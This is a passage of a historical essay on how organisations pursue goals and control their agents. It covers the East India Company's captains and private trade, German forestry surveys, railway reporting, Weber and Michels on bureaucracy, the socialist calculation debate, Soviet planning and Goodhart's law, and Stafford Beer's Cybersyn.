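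By 1657, six years after *Leviathan*, the Company had permanent capital, regular shareholders' meetings and a large administration, according to Erikson and Bearman (2006) in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*. An investor who wanted his money back now sold his share to someone else, so the Company could keep warehouses and staff in Asia from year to year. Its charter let it own property and make contracts regardless of who its shareholders were. A court, or board, of directors met in London, and a new director could consult the archive of letters and ships' journals to see what his predecessors had ordered and what had resulted.

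The Dutch East India Company (VOC) was founded in 1602. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) lists limited liability, freely transferable shares and well-defined managerial functions among the company's modern features, but rejects the idea that it was the forerunner of the modern corporation and calls it a hybrid. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2013) attributes the company's final form to piecemeal repairs of flaws in the original plan. The managers, for example, gained limited liability only after long experiments with ways to relieve the company's shortage of money.

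These arrangements made the companies hard to destroy. At the end of the seventeenth century, a political dispute over the English monopoly let a second company into the trade. The old Company's employees in Asia kept the newcomers out of the markets, and the two firms merged, with the old board carried over into the merged company. The episode is consistent with a company that pursued its goal by another route when the first was blocked, but equally consistent with directors and employees defending their own positions.

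### An order to Mokha

The directors' main difficulty was distance. Erikson and Bearman put the passage between London and the East at six to eight months. The *Prince Augustus*, one of their examples, left England on 25 November 1722 and reached Mokha, a port on the Red Sea, on 3 June 1723. Suppose the ship carried an order to buy coffee only below a certain price, and the price on arrival was higher. The first two dates below are real. The others assume normal passages, the six months the Company expected a ship to stay in the East, and a new sailing each November.

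| Date | Event | Latest news in London from Mokha |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 1722 | The ship leaves with the order | Spring 1722 or earlier |
| 3 June 1723 | The order arrives and the price is too high | Late 1722 or earlier |
| December 1723 | The ship starts home with a report | Mid-1723 at best, by another ship |
| June to August 1724 | The directors read the report | December 1723 |
| November 1724 | A new order leaves England | Spring 1724 at best |
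| June 1725 | The new order reaches Mokha | Late 1724 at best |

A correction arrived two years after the order it corrected, or three years after if the ship missed the season for sailing home.

The directors decided how many ships left London, where they went and how much silver they carried, but had far less control once a ship had passed the Cape. If a cargo disappointed them, they could rarely tell whether the market had been bad or the factor, the merchant who ran the Company's warehouse, had been cheating. The factors wrote the market reports and the ships' officers carried them home, so the directors depended on the people they wanted to check. The directors required oaths and bonds from their employees. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, wrote that the bond was for five hundred or a thousand pounds and left it to people's consciences how they had kept their oath.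 For much of the period the directors couldn't choose their captains freely, because the Company leased its ships and the owners sold the captaincies.

Some of the records were also wrong in predictable ways. The Company owed extra fees for crews of more than 100, and the most common crew size in the files is 99. Ships over 500 tons had to carry a chaplain, and many ships are listed at 499.

### The captains' private trade

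Until 1680 the Company took part in the "country trade", buying goods in one Asian port to sell in another. It then left this trade to individuals. Company captains were still supposed to collect their cargo and sail home, but many stayed to trade for themselves, using the Company's ships and crews.

Erikson and Bearman set out to measure the effect using catalogues of the journals and officers of the Company's ships, which cover 1,480 ships and more than 4,500 voyages between 1601 and 1835. For 85% of the voyages, the catalogues list every port with arrival and departure dates. They drew each port as a point and each trip between two ports as a line, and grouped the voyages into four-year periods.

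Captains did not record their illicit trade, so the researchers had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if it stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and also returned to a port it had already visited, since a captain with a cargo waiting had no other reason to double back. They left out voyages that only went back and forth between two ports, because the Company sometimes leased ships to local merchants for such trips. By this rule, 288 of the 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 counted as private trade.

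As a check, they looked at the captains' experience. A private trader had to deal with local officials, customs and bribes on his own, so he should have known the regions on his route.

| Regions the captain already knew | Voyages | Share counted as private trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 303 | 26% |
| 1 | 367 | 18% |
| 2 | 254 | 30% |
| 3 | 105 | 38% |
| 4 or more | 41 | 66% |

The share rises steeply with experience, except among complete newcomers. Erikson and Bearman attribute the exception to inexperienced captains often missing the season by mistake. If they are right, the rule probably also counts some slow voyages by honest captains as private trade.

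They then removed the private voyages from the network and compared what was left with the network after removing the same number of other voyages, matched by period and destination. They measured how well the ports hung together with

H = Σ (aᵢ / z)²

where z is the number of ports and aᵢ the number in each connected group. If 40 ports are all connected, H is 1. If they fall into two separate groups of 20, H is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

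Without the private traders, the 1712 network split in two between India and Indonesia, and the 1720 and 1728 networks split between the western and eastern Indian Ocean. Removing the matched voyages instead always did less damage. A further 100 random networks for each period gave the same result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports.

Part of this result follows from the definition of private trade. A voyage counts as private trade only if it is long and loops back, and such voyages tend to link many ports whatever the captain's motive. The matching took account of destination but not of the number of ports visited. The study firmly establishes that long, looping voyages tied the English network together. The claim that private profit drove them is an inference, but a good one given the captains' experience and the Company's own complaints.

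Captain Henry Kent left England in the *Dragon* in November 1752, bound for Bengal. He spent April to July in Madagascar, where he traded guns and alcohol for 74 slaves and took on 71 more from another Company ship. He sailed on to Madras and Calcutta, doubled back, and missed his season, which lost the Company a year. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. By Hobbes's rule, Kent's slaving was his own act, because he had no authority for it. But he used the Company's ship, and his route is part of the Company's trading network.

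### Why the company was not one planner

Erikson and Bearman think it unlikely that the directors encouraged all this on purpose. The directors did allow officers generous cargo space for private goods between Asian ports, partly because the pay was low and 15 to 20% of the men died each season. But the Company's letters are full of demands for speed and complaints about late ships, and the directors offered bonuses to punctual captains. The fees for keeping leased vessels too long may have consumed up to 36% of a season's profits.

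Between 1680 and 1760, the most important feature of the Company's network was the trade that captains carried on between ports along the way. A model of individual captains predicts this better than a model of the Company as a single planner seeking quick and regular cargoes, which would predict direct voyages between England and a few ports. To explain the captains' trade, it is enough to assume that they had free cargo space, that prices differed between ports, and that nobody within 6,000 miles could stop them.

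The single-agent description fits the Company's treatment of its captains better. From 1660 to 1780, successive directors tried to stop the captains' delays, and they changed their methods when oaths and bonds failed. The Company gained control once victory in Bengal had given it more resources, and after 1760 more ships called at fewer ports. The Company therefore passes the tests of persistence and correction for this one aim. If it had achieved the aim in 1700, English ships would have connected far fewer markets.

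The VOC came closer to central planning. It kept the country trade for itself and ran its Asian business from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there protected their existing income and failed to open a direct trade with China, and in the long run the Dutch lost ground to the English. But this comparison covers only two companies, which differed in many ways besides their control of captains.

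### Was the conquest of Bengal anyone's plan?

In June 1756 the nawab of Bengal, who ruled the province nominally for the Mughal emperor, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. An expedition from Madras under Robert Clive recaptured it, and in June 1757 defeated the nawab at Plassey after secretly agreeing to replace him with one of his own commanders. Clive and his colleagues in Bengal certainly planned the overthrow, but a letter to London and its answer took at least a year, so the directors can hardly have ordered it.

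Even Clive's group did not plan an empire. Erikson and Bearman summarise a standard account in which English residents trading for themselves tried to avoid local taxes, and their quarrels drew first the Company and then the British government into Indian politics, from which neither could withdraw. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which gave it land revenue to pay the army it now had.

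British India is nearly a case of rulers trying to change course while the administration carried on. In 1784 Parliament explicitly prohibited schemes of conquest there, declaring them against the wish, honour and policy of the nation. The Company still pursued conquest under several governors, taking territory from Mysore, in southern India, in 1792 and again in 1799.

Two other explanations remain. First, officers in India gained promotion and prize money from war, and each new governor faced the same hostile neighbours, so a model of the Company's individual members also predicts expansion. Second, the prohibition may have been half-hearted. Choi's *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* notes that historians disagree about how far the Company and the Crown enforced their rules against misconduct. If London seldom punished a governor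 who disobeyed and won, its declarations are weak evidence of what it wanted.

### Adam Smith's criticism and the replies

Adam Smith blamed the East India Company's problems on its joint-stock form, in which directors managed other people's money. He argued in 1776 that fraud and abuse were "inseparable" from running so large a company and that the English public bore the cost. He thought a joint-stock company could do without a monopoly only in a business that managers could reduce to routine, such as banking, insurance or canals, whereas trade with distant markets required constant judgement. He also thought the Company's goals in Bengal conflicted, because as ruler it had an interest in the province's prosperity, but as a merchant it wanted to buy the province's goods as cheaply as possible.

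The economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas argue that the chartered companies were efficient for their time because they handled so many similar transactions each year. A company with salaried staff and written reports could, in their view, do this more cheaply than separate merchants negotiating each transaction. S. R. H. Jones and Simon Ville objected that the companies' histories contain abundant evidence of cheating and of largely unsuccessful attempts to stop it.

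Erikson and Bearman argue that the captains needed the Company's ships, warehouses and protection, and that the Company needed markets that only disobedient captains would explore. They agree with Smith that traders following their own interests built the market, but not that the monopoly only held them back. Their data can't show whether independent merchants would have done better, because every voyage in the catalogue was the Company's.

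## State surveys, railways and the theory of bureaucracy, 1750 to 1940

The East India Company's directors could not see what their captains did beyond the Cape. German princes had similar trouble keeping track of forests a day's ride away, even though they earned revenue from the timber. In the second half of the eighteenth century, the princes' officials began to count the trees.

### Counting the forest

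James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with these officials, his main example of legibility. A prince's treasury wanted one figure from a forest, the value of the timber it could yield each year. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a method that required almost no arithmetic in the woods. Assistants walked side by side through the forest with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and hammered the right nail into each trunk. An assistant who set out with 200 nails for the largest size and came back with 140 had marked 60 such trees. Foresters then multiplied the count for each size by the volume of a standard tree of that size. If trees took a hundred years to mature, felling one-hundredth of the forest each year would give a steady income.

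The tables left out almost everything else that people took from a forest. Villagers fed their animals on leaves, cut branches for fences and fuel, stripped bark for tanning and tapped resin. None of this earned the treasury much, so the foresters did not measure it.

The foresters also changed the forest to suit the tables. In Slate Star Codex's retelling of Scott's story, they cleared the mixed woods and planted Norway spruce in an evenly spaced grid. Trees of one species and one age were easy to count, and a crew with little training could fell them.

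A cadastral map, which shows the owner and area of every plot, lets an official assess a land tax without relying on what villagers tell him. From 1798 France similarly taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an inspector could count from the street. Scott reports that people responded by building houses with fewer openings.

### What happened to the spruce

According to Scott, the first planted spruce grew very well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the second planting often did worse. He relies on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly reduced production by 20 to 30%. Foresters tried to replace what they had removed by putting up nesting boxes and bringing in ant colonies.

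Later measurements don't show a general decline. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) used experimental plots that foresters had set up from about 1872 and measured 10 to 20 times since. On 36 plots of pure, even-aged spruce, the volume of wood grew about 10% faster in 2000 than in 1960, though many of the plots had carried successive plantings. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, with nitrogen from the air probably helping. But these changes could hide a loss of soil fertility, and the study had no mixed forest for comparison.

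More importantly for Scott's argument, the study excluded plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, the dangers that concern critics of single-species planting. Öko-Institut's *Earlier estimation of developments in the CO2 storage capacity of forests* reports that Germany lost so much spruce between 2017 and 2022 that its forests became a source of carbon dioxide, while its deciduous trees went on absorbing it. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reprints part of a *Science* article about a couple near Schwenda who had planned to sell their rows of spruce, but within four years brambles covered the hillside. So Scott seems to be wrong if he means that planted spruce always grows worse with each planting, but right that a forest designed for timber alone can be fragile. Even the second point needs some care, because the recent losses came in a much hotter and drier climate than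 eighteenth-century foresters could have planned for.

Historians of forestry also give reasons to doubt that "the state" did all this. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that German forests never had a single central administration except in the Nazi period and in East Germany. They report that forest cover commonly shrank until modern forestry arrived, then recovered. Scott's comparison with an old mixed forest overlooks the possibility that without modern forestry there would have been no forest.

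The anthropologist James Ferguson admired the book, as Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott’s Seeing Like a State (1998)* notes, but he raised a different objection in 2005. Scott had claimed that large companies simplify the world much as states do. Ferguson replied that oil companies in Angola worked offshore or in guarded compounds and made no attempt to map or reorganise the rest of the country. If he is right, a firm needs records only of what it uses, whereas a state that taxes everyone needs records of everyone.

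Forestry also shows how slowly an administration may learn whether its plan is working. The Company's directors waited about two years to correct an order to Mokha. But someone who planted spruce in 1800 would have died long before the second crop could be measured, so only an office that kept records could compare the first and second crops.

### Fifty miles and five hundred

Railway managers had to correct mistakes within hours. The New York and Erie Railroad, which opened its main line of about 450 miles in 1851, cost more per mile to run than short lines did. Daniel McCallum, who became its general superintendent in 1854, argued that long roads failed because they had kept the methods of short ones, not because of length itself. In a passage that Quotewise's *Daniel McCallum* reproduces, he explained that the superintendent of a fifty-mile road could be out on the line all the time and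 knew every employee, so even a poor system might succeed. He argued that nobody could do this on a road of five hundred miles.

McCallum wanted each employee to have definite duties, enough power to carry them out, and a superior who would soon know if he failed to do so. An employee took orders only from the person directly above him, because McCallum thought a foreman could not keep discipline if senior officers gave orders to his men. In *New York and Erie Railroad organizational diagram* (1855), McCallum and Henshaw drew this structure as a plant, with the directors at the root and the divisions of the line as branches. *A proper division of responsibilities* quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler, who considered the diagram one of the first organisation charts in American business.

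If a freight train had reached Owego, in southern New York, forty minutes late because an axle had overheated, the report would have travelled as follows.

1. The conductor told the station's telegraph operator the cause. He had to do this whenever a freight train was more than half an hour late or a passenger train more than ten minutes late.
2. The operator telegraphed the general superintendent's office.
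3. A clerk entered the delay in a table that showed the position of the trains in both directions on every division.
4. If the superintendent wanted to reprimand the conductor, he did so through the officer in charge of the division.
5. The office kept the table. If the same engine or the same stretch of line kept causing delays, someone could find this out months later.

News therefore went directly to the top, while orders passed down through each level of the hierarchy. Economists later calculated how much of a leader's intention can be lost at each level.

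McCallum also required conductors and station agents to report daily on some of the same matters, so that each report could be checked against the other. This addressed the delegation problem better than the East India Company's oaths. A conductor who invented an excuse risked being contradicted by an agent who had no reason to protect him, although the two could still collude.

He told the company that a respectable number of directors disagreed with him about discipline. The engine drivers struck over his rules, and he resigned in 1857. By then his methods had admirers elsewhere, and Vose's *Handbook of Railroad Construction* devotes a section of its management chapter to the Erie.

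### From memory to files

Most companies of the time still relied largely on somebody's memory for what they had agreed with a customer or supplier. JoAnne Yates's 1989 book *Control Through Communication* studies how this changed. According to AcaWiki's summary, it connects the growth of large American firms with the ideas of systematic management that spread between the 1850s and the 1920s. In a passage quoted by News Aegis, Yates writes that advocates of these ideas wanted to depend on "an organizational, rather than individual, memory".

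The change depended on simple office equipment. Before then, a typical office copied its outgoing letters into a bound book in date order and stored incoming letters separately, often folded in pigeonholes. To follow a dispute with a supplier, a clerk had to search both places or ask whoever had dealt with it. Typewriters and carbon paper produced loose copies. Vertical files, which were on display at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, let a clerk keep the letters sent, the letters received and the internal notes on one subject in the same folder.

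Managers also began writing to one another in memos, which left out the courtesies of a letter and dealt with a single subject, named at the top, so that a clerk who knew nothing about it could file them. A new manager could then read the folder and take up the matter where his predecessor had left it.

People still held some of the memory. *RE-MEMBERING IDENTITY* describes career advice that told secretaries to train their own memories as well as look after the files. If a firm's only experienced secretary left, the firm might still have all its papers but be unable to find the one it needed. A folder, like the forester's table, also contained only what someone had thought worth writing down.

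### Weber's account of bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber described an organisation in which offices, files and rules are developed as far as possible. His main text on bureaucracy appeared after his death in 1920. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) stresses that his model is an ideal type, a deliberately pure case for comparison with real administrations, and that later readers mistook it for a description of them.

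The first feature is the fixed office. Each office has set duties and limited powers, and a higher office supervises it. Weber adds, in a passage reprinted in *Bureaucracy*, that the higher office may not simply take over the lower one's work, and that an office tends to continue under a new holder even after it has fulfilled its task.

The second is the written file. In *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, Weber says that modern offices depend on documents and the clerks who keep them.

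The third is the general rule. According to the summary of Weber's model in *Sociological Theory*, rules make separate instructions for each case unnecessary. The official decides which category a case belongs to and treats it accordingly.

The last is a trained, salaried staff. Officials qualify by examination, work full time and can expect a career. They do not own their posts, unlike the East India captains who had bought theirs and expected a return.

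Suppose an official who grants building permits retires. His successor takes on the same duties, can see from the files what he has already approved, and has rules for deciding the next application. These features make her conduct largely independent of who she is. Training, by contrast, makes her resemble the man she replaces. Her salary and career prospects influence her only if she wants to keep the job and be promoted. So even in Weber's pure case, predicting what the office will do requires some assumptions about its members.

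In *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”*, Weber (1909) told a conference in Vienna that the technical superiority of bureaucracy was as clear as that of machine tools over manual work. He was referring to its speed, precision and continuity. But he also warned of a society in which people could hope only to become slightly bigger cogs.

In Weber's theory, a bureaucracy's goals come from outside it. In a 1919 lecture, Weber said that an official should carry out an order he thinks mistaken as faithfully as if he agreed with it, while the politician who gave the order answers for it. He noted that when Bismarck fell from power in 1890, the ministers Bismarck had chosen carried on working as if one part of a machine had been replaced. Weber thought a conqueror could use the same officials by changing the few people at the top. Weber's bureaucracy is therefore extremely durable, and it remains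 able to pursue whatever goal its current master sets.

Weber did not think that masters always got their way, because officials know far more about their business than a minister or king does and can keep that knowledge secret. His example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose orders to abolish serfdom failed, according to Weber, because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Many of the local officials were nobles from the same districts, where landowners depended on the serfs' labour. Their private interests could explain why they ignored the orders, even if the administration had no goal of its own. The example therefore does not clearly supply the case that was missing for Uruk and Ur, in which an administration defied its ruler.

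### Leaders who protect the organisation

Robert Michels knew Weber and had been active in the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). His *Political Parties* (1911) argues that even a party devoted to democracy ends up under the control of a few leaders. *Oligarchy*, an extract from the book, starts from the claim that a class can form a collective will only by organising. But thousands of members can't meet every day to make decisions, so they appoint delegates. The delegates learn to negotiate, run the newspapers and manage the funds, until the members can't easily do without them. A worker who has become a party official also has a salary and a position to lose, and if the government closes the party down he may have to go back to the factory.

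Such leaders grow cautious because a general strike might advance socialism but might also empty the treasury and provoke a ban. Michels concluded that the organisation, which began as a means, becomes an end in itself.

The SPD's conduct in 1914 seems to support his theory. The party had more than a million members and had long opposed war. The government had outlawed its organisations from 1878 to 1890, and its leaders feared another ban. At the end of July they sent two of their colleagues to Zurich with party funds. On 3 August the party's deputies voted 78 to 14 in private to support the war loans, and the next day they all voted for them in parliament. A party that put its own survival first would have acted this way, but so would deputies who were patriotic or afraid of a Russian invasion, and many were both. When the war later divided the party, the leaders kept supporting the war,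 and their opponents formed a rival party in 1917. This suggests that keeping the organisation intact was not the leaders' only aim.

Robert Michels called it an iron law that professional functionaries take over large parties. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes him but accepts that they tend to do so. The best-known counterexample is the American printers' union, the subject of *Union Democracy* (1956), which TextbookRush mentions as a challenge to Michels. The union had two internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Printers earned good wages and had some standing, so an official who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much.

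### Rules that become ends

The American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in an essay of 1940. An office needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them with promotion and pensions. In time, officials come to value the rule for itself and no longer ask what it is for. They then apply it in situations that its authors had not foreseen, where it defeats its purpose. Merton's point is that the same discipline makes the office efficient in most cases and inefficient in unusual ones. (Soviet factories that met output targets with useless goods illustrate a related problem, in which people pursue the measure of a goal.)

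His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag and lived at an American base called Little America. Officials said they could not treat the base as American soil because that would mean ruling on an international question outside their powers. If the rule was meant to ensure that new citizens had a real connection with the country, the bureau's decision defeated its purpose.

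One can defend the officials, because if they had made an exception for a famous pilot, a less famous applicant could have asked for one too. Rules exist partly to ensure equal treatment. An observer has to know the rule's purpose before concluding that the officials had lost sight of it.

### Whose goals are these?

A sceptic can say that neither Michels nor Merton found a goal that belongs to the organisation. Although nobody assigned the goals they describe, particular people held them. The party leaders wanted to keep their positions, and the clerks wanted a quiet career or had come to like rules.

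The ends would survive those people. If every clerk in the naturalisation bureau had retired, the same training and promotions would soon have produced more clerks like them. This satisfies the test of persistence, but the sceptic can still predict the same behaviour from what the job rewards. The case of the printers' union supports the sceptic, because its officials had less to lose personally and put up with elections that threatened their positions.

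By the test of correction, the single-agent description suits Michels's party, the SPD, better than Merton's bureau. When something stood in the way of a goal, Merton's clerks applied the rule instead of looking for another way to reach it, so Dennett's design stance is enough to predict what they would do. The SPD's leaders prepared to work from abroad and then made peace with the government, two quite different ways of keeping the party alive. To show that the single-agent description is also better than a description of the leaders, one would need a case in which they protected the organisation even though doing so meant losing their own positions.

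## Prices, central plans and cybernetics since 1920

The officials Weber described administered countries whose economies ran mostly on private trade. During the First World War, governments began to allocate coal, steel and grain by order, and some socialists concluded that a peacetime state could run its whole economy this way. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath argued in 1919 that a fully administered economy would keep its accounts in physical quantities instead of money. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that the planners of such an economy would have no way to tell whether they were wasting resources.

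### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises grants that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people need most, but argues that they could not work out how best to produce them. Suppose the state considers building a railway. The line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machines. A private investor can express the savings and the costs in money and compare them. If the state owns all the means of production, nobody buys or sells iron or machines, so these have no market prices, and planners have no common unit for comparing the resources used with the transport improved. The state could still order the railway, but only on a vague estimate. Mises admits that calculation in money has limits too. For example, the builder of a waterworks cannot enter the beauty of a spoiled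 waterfall in his accounts, except perhaps as lost tourism.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find prices by trial and error. Consumers would shop in an ordinary market, while a central planning board would announce prices for steel, machines and the like. Managers would have to choose the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until the last unit cost as much as it sold for. If steelworks then offered 90 units at the announced price and users wanted 110, the board would raise the price and see whether the gap closed. It would not need to know how anyone made steel. Mitchell Langbert objects that political and bureaucratic processes are too inflexible to change prices as the scheme requires.

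In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the harder problem was getting the facts to whoever does the calculating. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central office as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision.

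In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Users economise without knowing which has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of the substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compares the price system to a telecommunications system in which each producer watches a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

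In the 1960s Lange returned to the argument and wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, which anticipates later comparisons of markets with AI models. He also conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer and would have to be left to the market. Speed is a good answer to the objection that there are too many equations to solve, but it does not answer Hayek, because the computer still needs the facts to put into them.

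### A market without a goal

If Hayek is right, a market processes information extremely well, because prices combine what thousands of people know and people act on those prices. Identifying a goal for the market is much harder. Tin users cut back when the price rises because each wants to save money, and a model of those users fully predicts the cutback. Adding a market-level goal of conserving tin would not improve the prediction.

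Hayek remarks that prices bring about the solution that a single mind might have reached if it had all the information, so an observer could treat the market as if it were that mind. Economists have similarly proved that the outcome of an idealised competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. But the weights depend on what each person owns. If a rich buyer loses his fortune, the outcome shifts towards other people's wishes, and the observer has to go back to the individuals to work out the new weights. Ascribing this goal to the market therefore predicts no better than modelling its members, and the goal no longer holds once wealth changes hands.

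Processing information and having a goal are therefore separate properties. A land registry also shows this on a small scale, but officials designed it, whereas Hayek stresses that nobody designed the price system.

### Two goods, and then two thousand

A planner who works in quantities faces a different task from Lange's board. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Each unit of coal requires 0.1 units of steel, each unit of steel requires 0.5 units of coal, and final users want 100 of each. The planner has to find outputs that satisfy

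coal = 100 + 0.5 × steel

steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

He might begin by ordering 100 units each of coal and steel. But the steelworks would burn 50 units of the coal and the mines would use 10 units of the steel, so he raises the orders to 150 units of coal and 110 of steel. Producing the extra coal and steel uses more of both, so he has to raise the orders again.

| Round | Coal ordered | Steel ordered | Coal left for final users | Steel left for final users |
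|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 150 | 110 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 155 | 115 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 157.5 | 115.5 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| Solution | 157.9 | 115.8 | 100 | 100 |

One round of correction removes most of the error, and three rounds nearly all of it. The number of possible input requirements rises from four with two goods, counting the coal that mines use themselves, to four million with two thousand goods. Most of these are zero because few industries use most goods directly. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) relies on that fact to argue that modern computers could solve such equations for millions of products.

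The example also takes the production methods as given, but Mises was worried about how to choose them. If miners can replace an hour of work with 0.2 units of steel, the planner has to know which is worth more. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate this in 1939, while working on a problem for a plywood trust. His method, now called linear programming, finds the best plan and also a value for each scarce input, without anyone trading it. This is a serious reply to Mises, but the planner still needs to know every method that every factory could use, and factories had reasons to withhold this information.

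### Planning in the Soviet Union

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, generally set a factory's preliminary target by taking the output it had already achieved and adding some growth. Ministries passed these targets down, and factories sent back requests for the materials they would need. For each major product, Gosplan then drew up a "material balance" with the expected supply on one side and the expected uses on the other.

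When uses exceeded supply, a full correction would have meant reworking the other balances, as in the table. The economist Herbert Levine, who studied Soviet supply planning in the 1950s, found that planners avoided this where they could. Instead, they told factories to use less material per unit of output, or they cut deliveries to low-priority users such as consumer industries. In the coal and steel economy, a planner who had stopped after one round could tell the steelworks to use 0.45 units of coal per unit of steel instead of 0.5. The steelworks would then need 49.5 units of coal, and the coal balance would close with half a unit to spare, though the steelworks might not be able to meet its steel target with that little coal.

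Factory managers knew their own capacity better than Gosplan did, which is an example of the delegation problem. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed people who had left the Soviet Union. Managers earned large bonuses for meeting the plan and lost them if they fell slightly short. But a manager who produced 120% of his target could expect planners to base the next target on the higher figure. Managers therefore had reason to hide capacity, ask for more material than they needed and beat the plan by only a little. Many factories also employed a *tolkach*, or "pusher", who travelled to obtain supplies that the factory had been allocated but had not received.

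Targets also affected what factories made. The economic historian Alec Nove recounts in *An Economic History of the USSR* that steelworks made sheet too heavy because their plans were in tons, and that lorries made useless journeys to meet plans in ton-kilometres. Khrushchev complained of factories that made heavy chandeliers because their targets were set by weight. The best-known story, about a factory that met its target with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* and should not be counted as a real case.

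In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, party secretary of the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. Officials had dairy cows and breeding stock slaughtered, and bought meat in other regions to hand over as Ryazan's own. The region announced success, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. Deliveries collapsed the next year because the breeding stock was dead. Larionov died in 1960, apparently by suicide.

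These stories reached print because they were absurd or scandalous, so they don't show how much of Soviet output was useless. The state did achieve several of its leaders' top priorities, including a large steel industry and modern weapons. Military representatives worked inside the arms factories and could reject bad goods, while ordinary shoppers could only go without. Treating the Soviet state as a single agent with fixed priorities gives reasonable predictions for steel and weapons but poor ones for chandeliers, which require knowing how planners measured output and what managers earned for it.

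### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Weight was a proxy measure, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal it is meant to track. An official in Moscow couldn't inspect every chandelier, but he could read a total in tons. As long as factories chose their designs for reasons other than weight, more tons probably meant more chandeliers. Once managers' bonuses depended on weight, they had a reason to make chandeliers heavier, and more tons no longer reliably meant more chandeliers.

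The British economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975. Officials had found a fairly stable statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart's law, as he stated it, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

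Whether and how badly a proxy fails depends on how much people gain by raising it and whether they can do so without serving the goal. For example, a count of accepted tanks is harder to inflate than a weight of lamps if an inspector drives each tank before accepting it. Proxy failure differs from goal displacement. Merton's clerks had come to value the rule for itself, but a Soviet manager could know that his chandelier was too heavy and still make it that way because he needed the bonus.

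### Stafford Beer's viable system

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, thought organisations could avoid some of this if they handled information more like an animal's nervous system does. He worked in cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The nervous system leaves most adjustments to the organs and involves the brain only when something goes wrong. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* (1972) applies this idea to companies in what he called the viable system model.

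In the model, an organisation needs five functions to survive. In a steel company, the first is the work of the plants. The second keeps the plants from disrupting one another, for example through a shared delivery schedule. The third allocates money among them and holds them to account, and the fourth watches markets and new technology. The fifth settles disputes between the third, which deals with current business, and the fourth, which looks ahead. It also decides what kind of company this should be. Each plant must contain the same five functions on a smaller scale.

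This is useful as a checklist, since a consultant can ask who, if anyone, performs the fourth function. But the theory is hard to test, because anyone who interprets the five functions loosely can find them in almost any organisation that still exists. It also doesn't show that the company has a goal of its own, since the people who perform the fifth function may simply be choosing a goal for it.

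### Project Cybersyn

In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, the Chilean state development corporation. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry and needed a way to manage it. By the end of that year the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other important industries. Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the management system that Beer and a Chilean team built. They could use only one mainframe computer, but they planned to connect the factories with 400 unused telex machines they had found in storage.

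An alert was meant to work as follows.

1. Engineers visited a factory, chose the figures worth watching and set a normal range for each.
2. The factory sent its figures to Santiago by telex, ideally every day.
3. A program called Cyberstride compared each new figure with the earlier ones. It estimated whether a change was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.
4. If something seemed wrong, the warning went back to the factory, which had some time to solve the problem itself.
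5. Only if it failed would the level above hear of it.

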